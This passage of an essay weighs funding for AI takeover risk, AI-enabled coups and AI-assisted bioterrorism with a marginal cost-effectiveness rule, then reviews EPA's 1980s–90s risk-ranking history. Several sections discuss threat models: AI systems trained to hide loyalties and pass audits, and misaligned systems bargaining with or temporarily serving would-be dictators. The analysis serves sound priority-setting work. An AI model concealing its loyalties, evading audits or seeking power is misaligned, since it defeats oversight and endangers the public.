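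In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards the view that a takeover by people would be worse than one by AI, rather than a tenth as bad. People who are willing to seize power are more likely than others to be cruel or vengeful, while developers may have at least partly succeeded in giving AI systems decent values. 80,000 Hours lists the possibilities that a dictator with secure power could let everyone live in great comfort and would have less reason to silence critics, but does not find them very convincing.

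If a coup is as bad as a takeover, it is a smaller risk only if it is less likely. The AI experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed did not think power centralization was less likely than misalignment to cause a catastrophe, though the survey's power centralization category was much broader than coups.

### Whether a coup would prevent a takeover

A critic of the tenth-as-bad argument pointed out that a coup might end the race between AI developers, a major cause of takeover risk. If a coup destroyed only a tenth of the future's value and a takeover destroyed all of it, preventing coups could do more harm than good.

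Suppose a takeover costs 1 and a coup costs h. Without a coup the chance of a takeover is p, and a coup removes a share q of that chance. Preventing the coup saves h but brings back the takeover risk that the coup would have removed, so the gain is roughly

h − q × p.

If h = 0.1 and p = 0.2, preventing a coup that would have ended all takeover risk (q = 1) has a value of 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so preventing ten such coups would do as much damage as one takeover. If the coup would have removed only a quarter of the risk (q = 0.25), preventing it has a value of 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. The table gives the result for other values, always with a coup a tenth as bad as a takeover.

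| Chance of a takeover without the coup | Coup removes all of it | Coup removes half | Coup removes a quarter | Coup removes none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.05 | +0.075 | +0.0875 | +0.1 |
| 20% | −0.1 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.1 |
| 50% | −0.4 | −0.15 | −0.025 | +0.1 |

(The formula slightly overstates the gain. If a takeover follows the coup anyway, the future is lost either way and the coup's own cost no longer matters. Allowing for that lowers the gain of 0.05 to 0.035.)

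The objection also weakens the case for coup work when the gain stays positive. If the gain is 0.05, preventing a coup is worth a twentieth of preventing a takeover, not a tenth. The next person would then do equal good on either problem even if 20 people worked on misalignment for each person on power concentration.

But the objection depends heavily on assuming that a coup would be a tenth as bad as a takeover. If a coup would be half as bad, preventing it is worthwhile for anyone who puts takeover risk below 50%, however much of that risk the coup would have removed. If it would be just as bad, preventing it can never do harm on this formula.

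### The replies

Finnveden thought the critic had a good point and agreed that the risk of AI takeover would probably be much lower after a coup. But in Finnveden's view, the coup would cause only part of that drop, and the rest would come from what the coup showed about AI. If AI systems seize a country for someone and then hand over the power, their developers have evidently managed to make them obey. An AI takeover was therefore unlikely even without the coup, and the coup has mostly replaced a future in which nobody seized power.

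In the formula, p should therefore be the chance of a takeover in the worlds where a coup succeeds. If that chance is 5% instead of 20%, preventing the coup gains 0.05 even if the coup would have removed all the risk.

Another participant doubted that the remaining risk would be much lower, because a coup might end the race inside one country while the international race continued. Finnveden replied that a country with a large lead in AI could soon end that race too, but accepted that this would not work if the race were close. The participant also suggested that misaligned systems might keep a human leader in place until they had more power, in which case the coup would begin an AI takeover. The participant added that a society that had allowed a coup had probably neglected security and audits, which also protect against misalignment.

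These doubts mostly support preventing coups. Suppose takeover risk is 40% in the worlds where coups succeed, because people there are careless, and a coup removes only a tenth of that risk, or 0.04. Preventing the coup then gains 0.1 − 0.04, or 0.06.

Davidson replied that people plotting a coup would probably increase the danger of a takeover. They would train AI systems to hide their loyalties and pass audits, deploy them widely without proper safeguards and carry out plans they did not fully understand. Misaligned systems could also offer ambitious people help in return for influence, much as the conquistadors exploited local rivalries. If a coup raised the chance of a takeover from 20% to 30%, q would be −0.5, and preventing the coup would gain 0.2. Failed coups would also increase the danger, without leaving anyone able to end the race.

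The objection holds only if a coup succeeds, stops rivals abroad, and leaves AI systems about as safe as before. A coup that does only some of these things seems more likely. But both sides are reasoning about an event that has never happened, and nobody has measured q. Someone who thinks a coup is a tenth as bad as a takeover and puts takeover risk at 50% should want to prevent coups only if q is below 20%.

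Work on takeover risk can also affect the risk of a coup. A head of state who knew that AI systems were misaligned would be foolish to give them control of a robot army. Davidson accepts that this deterrent to coups would disappear if everybody knew that researchers had solved alignment. If a project lowered takeover risk by one percentage point but made a coup two points more likely, and a coup is a tenth as bad as a takeover, the side effect would cancel about a fifth of the benefit.

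### Why 80,000 Hours does not send everyone to the neglected risk

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. For anyone well placed to work on it, however, doing so is probably their best option. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round for this work, worth $4 million.

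Part of 80,000 Hours' reasoning is that badly executed work could backfire. Publicity about how a small group could seize power might give someone the idea, and people who expect others to grab power may try to do it first. Blocking one route to power can also open another. For example, stricter government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a chief executive to stage a coup but might make it easier for officials to stage one. 80,000 Hours therefore prefers transparency rules and alignment audits, which would be harder to misuse than a detailed description of how a coup might work.

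This advice is compatible with the marginal rule, because a very neglected field can be an excellent choice for a few people but not for thousands. If newcomers lack judgement, their work may even increase the risk. An officer who accepted the case for coup work might fund two or three experienced teams instead of spending all $10 million on expanding the field.

### Engineered pandemics as the smaller risk

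Davidson also ranks AI-enabled coups above AI-assisted biological attacks by terrorists, though without having compared them in depth. Killing everyone with a pathogen is hard, few people want to do it, and almost everyone with power wants to build defences against it. But many people want more power, and some of them will control AI. A successful coup could also last for a very long time.

The argument is strongest for extinction, but a pandemic that killed 50 million people would still be a disaster, and some groups do want mass death. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause extinction, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). Such groups have so far lacked the ability, so biosecurity experts worry about AI that could help a novice make a pathogen.

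In *The Precipice*, Ord gave engineered pandemics about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and unaligned AI about 1 in 10. He said each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the pandemic figure were three times higher and the AI figure three times lower, pandemics would be the larger risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) questions whether even a factor of three is wide enough. It also says it is unclear whether "unaligned AI" includes systems that faithfully obey a power-hungry person, so the 1 in 10 might already cover some coups.

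If we take Ord's estimates at face value and assume the two risks are equally tractable, extra effort does more good in pandemic defence than in AI safety when pandemic defence gets less than a third as much effort. In 2025, Coefficient Giving granted less than a fifth as much for biosecurity as for AI safety, so on these assumptions the next dollar would do nearly twice as much good in biosecurity. But those are one funder's grants, and they leave out what governments spend on public health and what AI companies spend on safety.

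### What the 2017 cost estimate assumed

In 2017, Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate directly what it would cost to reduce the risk of extinction from biological weapons. Thorstad later reworked their estimate. They calculated the size of the risk in three ways and described all three results as rough guesses.

In the informal 2008 conference survey that Thorstad also cites, the median answer was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. Another estimate, by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, starts from a US assessment of laboratory research on potential pandemic viruses. They adjusted its figures to include deliberate misuse and research in other countries, which gave a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe.

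The remaining figures are extrapolated from past terrorism and war. In the data on biological and chemical terrorism, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. Extending that pattern to attacks that kill five billion people, and assuming that a tenth of them would lead to extinction, gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for war gives 0.5 in a million.

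The table converts these figures to a risk per century and a cost per year of human life saved. The assumptions are those of the version that Thorstad reworked: $250 billion removes 1% of the risk, and humanity would otherwise last a million years, with ten billion people alive at any time.

| Source of the risk estimate | Risk of extinction this century | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
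| 2008 survey | 2% | $0.13 |
| Research on pandemic viruses | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Pattern of past wars and terrorist attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

The highest risk estimate is more than 10,000 times the lowest, and none of the estimates is based on observing anything close to extinction. The deadliest biological attack that Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe killed an estimated 30,000 people, and the projection extends to five billion deaths, more than 100,000 times as many. They also warn that the historical record doesn't reflect technology that could make advanced weapons much easier to build.

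All that effort went into estimating the size of the risk. Every row of the table assumes the same tractability, with $250 billion removing a hundredth of the risk. If it removed a tenth, every cost in the table would be ten times lower, and if it removed only a thousandth, ten times higher. A funder choosing between pandemics and misalignment needs an estimate of tractability at least as much as the other numbers.

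The costs are also low only because they count future generations. If the calculation covers just the eight billion people alive today, with about 40 years left each, the survey's figure implies about $4,000 per year of life, and the pattern of past attacks implies between $560,000 and $1.6 million. (This ignores the smaller epidemics that the same spending would prevent, which could be a large part of its value.)

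Grilo (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of epidemic/pandemic preparedness*, starts from those more ordinary losses and estimates that epidemics and pandemics will kill an average of 1.61 million people a year. On Grilo's figures, preparedness costs about $420 for each year of healthy life it saves, and GiveWell's top charities are about four times as cost-effective. Grilo reaches the opposite conclusion from Millett and Snyder-Beattie about whether to fund preparedness, largely because Grilo counts different lives.

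### Estimates that include AI-assisted attacks

Newer studies estimate how much AI adds to the danger. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people are to cause an epidemic that kills at least 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Leading models now score far above expert virologists on a test of this kind, so at least part of that condition is no longer hypothetical.

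*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only attackers who act alone. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add an average of 12,000 deaths a year, a loss worth about $100 billion. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, with a great deal of uncertainty.

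The two studies give similar estimates of the increase in probability, 1.2 points in the survey and 0.85 in the other. This is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on judgements about what novices could do with AI help. The organisation Active Site tested this in a trial that gave some novices access to AI models while they did molecular biology in a laboratory. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They may have converged partly by copying one another.

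None of this directly supports Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. At a rate of 1.5% a year, a century would bring one or two epidemics of the kind in the survey. If one in 10,000 of them became an existential catastrophe, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed for laboratory pandemics, the risk over the century would be 0.015%, more than 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. For the risk to reach 1 in 30, about one in 45 of these epidemics would have to become an existential catastrophe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called their own figure somewhat arbitrary and excessively conservative, so the true risk could well lie between the two estimates. But if the risk is 0.015%, pandemic defence would have to be hundreds of times more neglected or tractable than takeover work to come first, and Kwa's argument about tractability makes that hard to believe.

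The $100 billion is the damage that AI-assisted attacks would do, and a funder still has to estimate how much of it a grant would prevent. Say the officer's $10 million paid for better screening of synthetic DNA orders. If each death counts as a loss of about $8 million, the value implied by the estimate, the grant would break even by removing only a ten-thousandth of one year's added risk. But on Grilo's figures, GiveWell's top charities could save about 2,300 lives with the same money. To match them, the grant would have to remove 19% of the added risk for a year, or about 2% of it for ten years.

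AI will also strengthen defence without the officer's help. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US panel that recommends biodefence policy, expects AI to spot unusual disease patterns, speed up the design of treatments and help investigators tell an attack from a natural outbreak. The commission thinks the US has badly underinvested in the capacity to evaluate the risks.

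### Measures that reduce several risks

Some work, such as alignment audits and strong information security inside an AI company, reduces more than one of these risks, so deciding which risk comes first matters less. Strong security can stop a terrorist group from stealing a model and removing its safeguards, and can make it harder for anyone, including a misaligned AI system, to tamper with the next model's training.

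The officer's total for the effects of such a measure depends on how bad each harm is. In this invented example, two grants cost the same, and the totals use two values for preventing a coup. The lower value (0.05) comes from the formula with h = 0.1, p = 0.2 and q = 0.25. The higher value (0.95) comes from raising h to 1 and keeping p and q the same.

| | Points off takeover risk | Points off coup risk | Total if preventing a coup is worth 0.05 | Total if it is worth 0.95 |
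|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on audits | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.195 |
| Other alignment research | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Research on audits helps with both risks, but it is the better grant only if preventing a coup is worth at least half as much as preventing a takeover. Covering several risks is an advantage only if the additional benefits make up for doing less about the main one.

Funders who organise their money by risk can easily undervalue this kind of work. Suppose a foundation has one programme for takeover and another for coups, and each accepts a grant of this size only if it is worth at least 0.12 points to that programme. The takeover staff would credit audits with 0.10. Even if preventing a coup is worth 0.95, the coup staff would credit them with 0.095. Both would reject the project, although its total value of 0.195 is well above 0.12. If the two programmes did share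 the cost, each might later claim the whole 0.195. The foundation should count the full benefit and the full cost once.

The benefits also depend on how people design the measure. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar regard senior executives as the greatest threat to a model's integrity, because executives can demand permissions that a hacker would have to steal. If a security project keeps out foreign spies but lets the chief executive change the training code, it reduces the risk of theft and has almost no effect on the risk of a coup. Auditors who look only at a model's behavior may catch accidental misalignment but miss a loyalty that experts have deliberately hidden, so the three researchers want auditors to see the training data and the code.

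The experts whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed doubted that $10 million would do much to protect models from theft. The officer might therefore get more from funding a smaller project, such as a method for several people to approve each change to a model's training code, than from funding a share of a company's whole security budget.

Some measures reduce one risk and increase another. Sharing powerful AI systems widely would make it harder for one group to dominate, but it could also give terrorists dangerous abilities. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would set access separately for each ability. They would share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, and keep weapons design from the public, with several government bodies overseeing it.

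Merging all advanced AI development into one government project is harder to divide up in this way. A single project would face less domestic competition and might therefore be more careful about misalignment, but whoever controlled it would have no rival who could check its systems for secret loyalties. Suppose it lowered takeover risk by 0.3 points and raised the risk of a coup by one point. The project would be a net gain of 0.25 points if preventing a coup is worth 0.05 times as much as preventing a takeover, and a net loss of 0.65 points if it is worth 0.95 times as much.

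## The US Environmental Protection Agency's attempt to put the worst risks first

In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began ranking environmental problems by size. It spent more than a decade working out how the ranking should affect its budget. This attempt to apply the size rule is much better documented than most.

The effort began after Congress rewrote the hazardous waste law in 1984 and EPA suddenly needed far more staff and money to carry it out. Al Alm, then the deputy administrator, had to make room in the budget and had no method for deciding which programmes to cut. He told the story in *Setting Environmental Priorities*, a 1991 issue of the agency's magazine, *EPA Journal*. At his request, the policy office studied the question and found a wide gap between the risks and the money spent on them. But no other office had taken part, and programme managers were wary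 of the results. The agency then repeated the study with about 75 senior staff from all its programmes and published it in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*.

### Ranking 31 problems

Richard Morgenstern, who directed the policy analysis office, describes the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987). The staff divided the field into 31 problems, such as abandoned hazardous waste sites and pesticide residues on food, that roughly matched existing laws and programmes. Four groups then ranked the problems, one each for cancer, other illness, damage to nature, and "welfare", which meant losses such as corroded materials and hazy views. They did not try to combine the four rankings.

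The staff ranked the risks that remained with existing controls in place. They deliberately left out how far each risk could be reduced and at what cost. This kept the work manageable. It also made the project less threatening to the participants, because the results could not translate directly into budget recommendations. In the cancer part of the study, EPA told readers not to treat the ranking as a list of priorities for regulation.

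The staff had to guess more than they had expected. For example, they had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, which together posed a moderately high risk. Little or no data existed on the hundreds or thousands of other chemicals that might belong in the same category. The risk from the whole category might be only slightly higher than the risk from those 30 if EPA had studied the worst chemicals first, but it could be much higher if EPA had not.

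No problem ranked high on all four lists. The table compares some of the results with the agency's effort and with opinion polls from the time.

| Problem | Remaining risk, according to EPA staff | EPA's effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
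| Global warming | High for nature and welfare | Low | Low |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

EPA's effort followed public concern more closely than the staff's estimates of risk. Public concern could also change quickly. In polls described in EPA Journal, the share of Americans who called accidental oil spills a very serious problem rose from 38% in 1988 to 60% in 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska.

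Morgenstern did not conclude that the agency had its priorities wrong, since some problems, such as water pollution from factories and sewage works, looked small because EPA had worked hard on them. But the risks from hazardous waste appeared low even though nobody had spent much on it in the past, so only the waste programmes looked like possible places to save money.

Morgenstern suspected that money should move towards large risks that received little effort. He thought the first actions in any programme were probably the most cost-effective, and that the first steps against a large risk, such as research and public education, were probably very good value even if the risk was hard to regulate. This is similar to the reasoning for dividing the size of a risk by the effort already spent on it. Morgenstern admitted that the staff had not done the analysis to support his view. EPA had no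 clear legal authority over indoor air, so it was far from obvious how much its money could do about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in people's basements.

### From the worst risks to the best opportunities

The 1987 ranking had little effect on EPA's priorities, according to Alm. But it impressed William Reilly, who was running two conservation organisations at the time and became the agency's administrator in 1989. Reilly asked the agency's outside scientific advisers to check the ranking and suggest ways to reduce the risks. A committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers wrote the resulting report, the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990).

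The committee praised the 1987 study for making the comparison at all, but found serious faults in it. Many of the 31 problems were too broad to assess confidently. The list also mixed pollutants with sources of pollution, such as mining waste, and with the people exposed, such as workers. The staff had taken their categories from existing programmes, so they left out habitat destruction and species loss, which the committee considered two of the gravest risks to nature. The committee's health panel doubted that anyone could rank health risks accurately with the available data.

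The committee therefore sorted risks into broad groups instead of ranking them one by one. Its high-risk group for nature also included climate change and the thinning of the ozone layer, while its low-risk group included oil spills and groundwater pollution. Its first recommendation was that EPA should target "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", which is close to the marginal rule. A panel led by Alm reviewed 13 problems and gave 60 examples of measures against them. It suggested comparing measures by cost, speed, likelihood of success and the size of the reduction, among other things. Four of the 13 problems had not ranked high in 1987, so the panel did not assume that the best measures would always address the largest risks.

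But the committee also wrote in the same report that the country should aim its resources at the problems posing the greatest risks. Members of Congress took up that simpler version. Senator Steve Symms summarised the advice as "highest risk first", and Representative Don Ritter called for a "worst first" policy.

Symms defended the policy by comparing it to paying off several loans, where the borrower should start with the one that has the highest interest rate. But this comparison supports the marginal rule. Suppose someone has a $200,000 mortgage at 4% and owes $2,000 on a credit card at 20%. Putting a spare $100 toward the mortgage saves $4 a year, while putting it toward the card saves $20, so the smaller debt should come first. Alm argued that managers must in the end rank how much risk they can reduce, because a moderately high risk may be cheap to reduce while a higher one is expensive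 and difficult.

### The national debate

When Reilly called for a national debate on risk in 1991, the EPA had 17,000 employees, and about 100 congressional committees and subcommittees claimed a share of environmental policy. Reilly complained that the law had rarely, if ever, directed the agency to look for the best opportunities to reduce risk overall.

Defenders of ranking pointed out that the budget was limited. John Graham, who directed a centre for risk analysis at Harvard, argued that every environmental problem has supporters in Congress, industry and the agency, and that without a comparison they all press their claims separately. Lee Thomas, who had led EPA when it produced the 1987 study, thought a rough comparison was enough to set basic priorities.

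Others accepted comparison but thought a list of risks was a poor way to do it. Adam Finkel, then at the research institute Resources for the Future, wanted EPA to control even small risks when the solution was cheap, and to show how uncertain its estimates were. A well-known comparison had found that aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen in peanut butter, was 18 times as dangerous as traces of the chemical Alar in apple juice. Using standard methods, Finkel calculated that a consumer could be 90% sure only that the peanut butter was between 300 times more dangerous and 30 times less dangerous than the apple juice. There was a one in three chance that the apple juice was worse.

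A single new finding could also change an estimate greatly. In 1991 NASA reported that the ozone layer over the United States had thinned by almost 5% since 1978, nearly twice as much as scientists had thought a few months before. EPA's forecast of extra American deaths from skin cancer over the next 50 years rose 21-fold, to 200,000.

Some critics objected to ranking itself. Lawrie Mott of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, compared it to triage on a battlefield, in which a few problems would get attention and the rest would languish. Mott thought the country should look for more money instead of setting one programme against another. That is a fair point about the size of the budget, which Congress could have increased, but the agency would still have had to decide where to spend the next dollar.

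The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that people reasonably care about what a risk means as well as its size. From 1987 to 1989 terrorists killed nobody in the United States, while lightning killed more than 200 people. Yet people worried more about terrorism, because it is an attack on the principles they live by. Sagoff thought that negligent handling of hazardous waste caused justified outrage in the same way, even if it did little harm. The figures also illustrate a problem that Sagoff was not discussing, which is that three years without deaths provide almost no evidence about the chance of a rare disaster. In September 2001 terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning.

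Bernard Goldstein, who chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on risk assessment, objected on practical grounds that a ranking can cover only dangers that someone has measured. He thought EPA's most important achievement was preventing dangers from arising, for instance through quick laboratory tests that lead manufacturers to abandon a harmful chemical before it reaches the market. Nobody can count the birth defects that such a test prevented, so a budget that followed the ranking might cut the agency's best work.

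Supporters and critics of EPA's approach met in Annapolis, Maryland, in November 1992. *Worst things first* (Finkel and Golding, 1994) collects their papers and compares the approach with three alternatives. In one chapter, *Unequal Environmental Protection*, Bullard (1994) argues for including environmental justice in these decisions. A national total does not show who bears a risk, so a risk that is small nationally may fall almost entirely on a few poor neighbourhoods next to waste sites. In *Not by Risk Alone*, Shifrin similarly warned that budgets based only on the size of risks would leave out how fairly the risks are spread and what it costs to change course.

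Most of these objections apply to the marginal rule as well. A funder who knew exactly how many deaths each dollar would prevent could still reasonably care about who was in danger and who was to blame.

### What a low ranking can hide

Drinking water is one of the greatest health risks in many developing countries. It is much safer in the United States because water companies treat it and the law makes them do so. A ranking of remaining risks counts only the harm that gets past the treatment works, so it cannot show how much harm would follow if the treatment stopped. (Drinking water did not come near the bottom of every list. The 1990 committee still counted it among the high risks to health, because of lead, chloroform and microbes at the tap.)

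Suppose a water programme costs $1 billion a year and keeps deaths at 100 a year instead of 10,000. Suppose also that indoor air kills 1,000 people a year and has no programme. Indoor air ranks first because it kills ten times as many people. But moving the whole $1 billion to indoor air would cause 9,900 more water deaths a year and prevent at most 1,000 deaths from indoor air.

Moving the last $50 million might still be a good idea. If that money pays for extra tests of water that is already clean, cutting it might lead to two deaths, while spending it on radon detectors might save 100 lives. To decide, the government needs to know what each programme's last dollars achieve, which the number of remaining deaths does not show.

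Both studies assumed that existing programmes would continue. Morgenstern said explicitly that the 1987 results could guide decisions about where to add effort, but not about where to cut it. This made the results much less useful than they looked, because EPA's budget was growing slowly and new work usually had to take money from old work. Frank Mirer, who ran the United Auto Workers' health and safety department, feared that talk of new priorities would become a pretext for dropping existing protections.

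### The price of a year of life

Applying the marginal rule means comparing measures rather than risks, because only measures have costs. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compared 587 measures that save lives, using published estimates adjusted where possible to common definitions. The last column of this table shows what $10 million would buy at each median cost.

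| Kind of measure | Median cost per year of life saved | Years of life for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 | 526 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 | 208 |
| Controlling toxins | $2,800,000 | 3.6 |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 | 238 |

The median measure against toxins cost almost 150 times as much per year of life saved as the median medical measure. Even if the cost estimates for toxin control were ten times too high, the gap would still be about fifteenfold. But costs varied widely around the medians. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. A funder who chose medicine over toxin control because of the medians could still pick a medical project that was very poor value. Toxin control also protects wildlife and prevents illnesses that do not kill, and counting only years of life saved leaves out both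 benefits.

In a 1996 book chapter, Tengs and the Harvard risk analyst Graham estimated that moving money from expensive measures to cheap ones could save about 60,000 more lives a year. Graham called the failure to do so "statistical murder". In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling disputed how people used this figure. She argued that Graham encouraged the mistaken belief that federal regulations were killing 60,000 Americans a year, and that the underlying research depended on controversial moral judgements about whose lives are worth saving.

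The first criticism is right, because the money would not have moved by itself. Companies pay much of the cost of controlling pollution. If the government repealed a rule on emissions from phosphorus plants, the savings would go to the plants' owners, not to heart patients. Published estimates can also cover measures that no agency ever adopted, so there is no spending on them to move. The 60,000 lives are what a planner with full control of the spending might save, so the figure is a poor guide to the effect of cutting a particular regulation.

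A summary of the research by the think tank NCPA shows how the cost estimates depend on moral judgements. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life every ten years, which is $28 million per life. The summary puts the cost at $5.4 million per year of life, so each life saved counts as only about five years of life. Either most of the victims would have been old, or the researchers gave less weight to years far in the future. Someone who thinks every death matters equally would rank the measures differently.

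The figures also need checking. The same summary puts the cost of seat belts in a small share of school buses at $1.6 million a year to save one child's life each year, and also at $2.8 million per year of life. A child who survives might live another 60 years, which would make the cost about $27,000 per year of life, roughly a hundredth of the stated figure, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The summary's figures for heart transplants are consistent, since $253 million for 1,600 years of life is about $158,000 a year.

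### What became of the ranking

By 1991 EPA's offices had written four-year plans aimed at high-risk problems, and the agency was trying to make its budget follow them. The money often did not match the plans. The 1990 committee had named lead as a danger in both air and drinking water, and Senator Joseph Lieberman called it the most significant environmental risk to American children, but EPA asked for only $4 million to carry out its lead strategy in 1992. EPA also called pollution prevention a top priority, but Shifrin reports that the agency requested $11.3 million for prevention research, less than the cost of cleaning up one failed recycling plant. One official doubted that this was enough to produce much research.

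The law was a large part of the reason. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that about a dozen environmental laws, each with its own standards, gave EPA little flexibility to set priorities across the whole agency. In testimony to the Senate in 2000, EPA said that it did not use comparative risk as a "bright-line, mechanistic" way to set priorities and most likely never would. It had to meet deadlines set by Congress and respond to communities worried about local problems, and it had no agreed way to rank cancer risk against the loss of oyster beds. EPA also said that it sometimes acted on smaller risks when the measures against them were cheaper and more effective.

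EPA ranked risks for longest within individual programmes. It used estimates of emissions and health effects to help decide the order in which it would regulate 174 categories of industrial sources of toxic air pollution, and it combined three rankings to choose 33 air pollutants to control in cities. Most of these comparisons were between similar kinds of harm, and Congress had told the agency to make them. EPA also spent about $1 million a year during the 1990s helping states, cities and tribes do their own rankings. It told the Senate that comparative risk was bringing more environmental benefit for every dollar, but gave no supporting figures.

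### What carries over to AI

Researchers can use hospital and road accident records to count deaths from many of the hazards that Tengs and colleagues compared. EPA's data were weaker. The risk analyst Warner North pointed out in 1991 that the agency's cancer figures were mostly projections from animals given high doses, and that the true risk could be zero. Still, some environmental hazards had a record of deaths, and researchers could test others on animals, whereas nobody has such a record for an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup.

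Some of the harm from misuse can be measured, because hospitals and banks can count their losses from cyberattacks. An analyst could therefore estimate the cost per dollar of loss prevented for several cybersecurity measures, but would have to leave the table's rows for takeover and coups blank. Goldstein's objection applies strongly here. A foundation officer could reasonably use the table to choose between two cybersecurity grants, but one who treated the blank rows as zero benefit would always choose cybersecurity, however large the other risks were.

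A ranking of AI risks can also repeat EPA's mistake with categories. The 1987 study missed the loss of habitats because no programme dealt with it. A funder who listed risks from existing AI safety programmes could easily miss power concentration, because so few people work on it. The usual AI categories are also mixed, much as EPA's were, since misuse describes who causes a harm, misalignment describes how it happens and power concentration describes the result.

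The AI experts surveyed in 2025 also estimated remaining risk, since their business-as-usual scenario kept existing practices in place. If AI-assisted biological attacks ranked among the smaller risks in a later survey, the danger might always have been small, or AI companies' safeguards might be working. A company that relaxed its safeguards because of the ranking would be making the same mistake as a city that stopped treating its water. To distinguish the two explanations, experts would have to give a third estimate, of the risk without the existing safeguards.

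A private foundation is much freer than EPA to act on such estimates, because it has no deadlines from Congress and can move money between programmes without asking a committee. EPA's trouble in shifting its budget therefore does not show that a foundation would have the same trouble. Public AI regulators may well have it, if legislatures give them a separate law and deadline for each danger that alarms voters.

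The officer could follow Alm's panel, which listed mostly large problems and a few smaller ones, then compared specific measures. For power concentration, the officer would ask what a particular audit or contract rule would cost and how likely it is to work.
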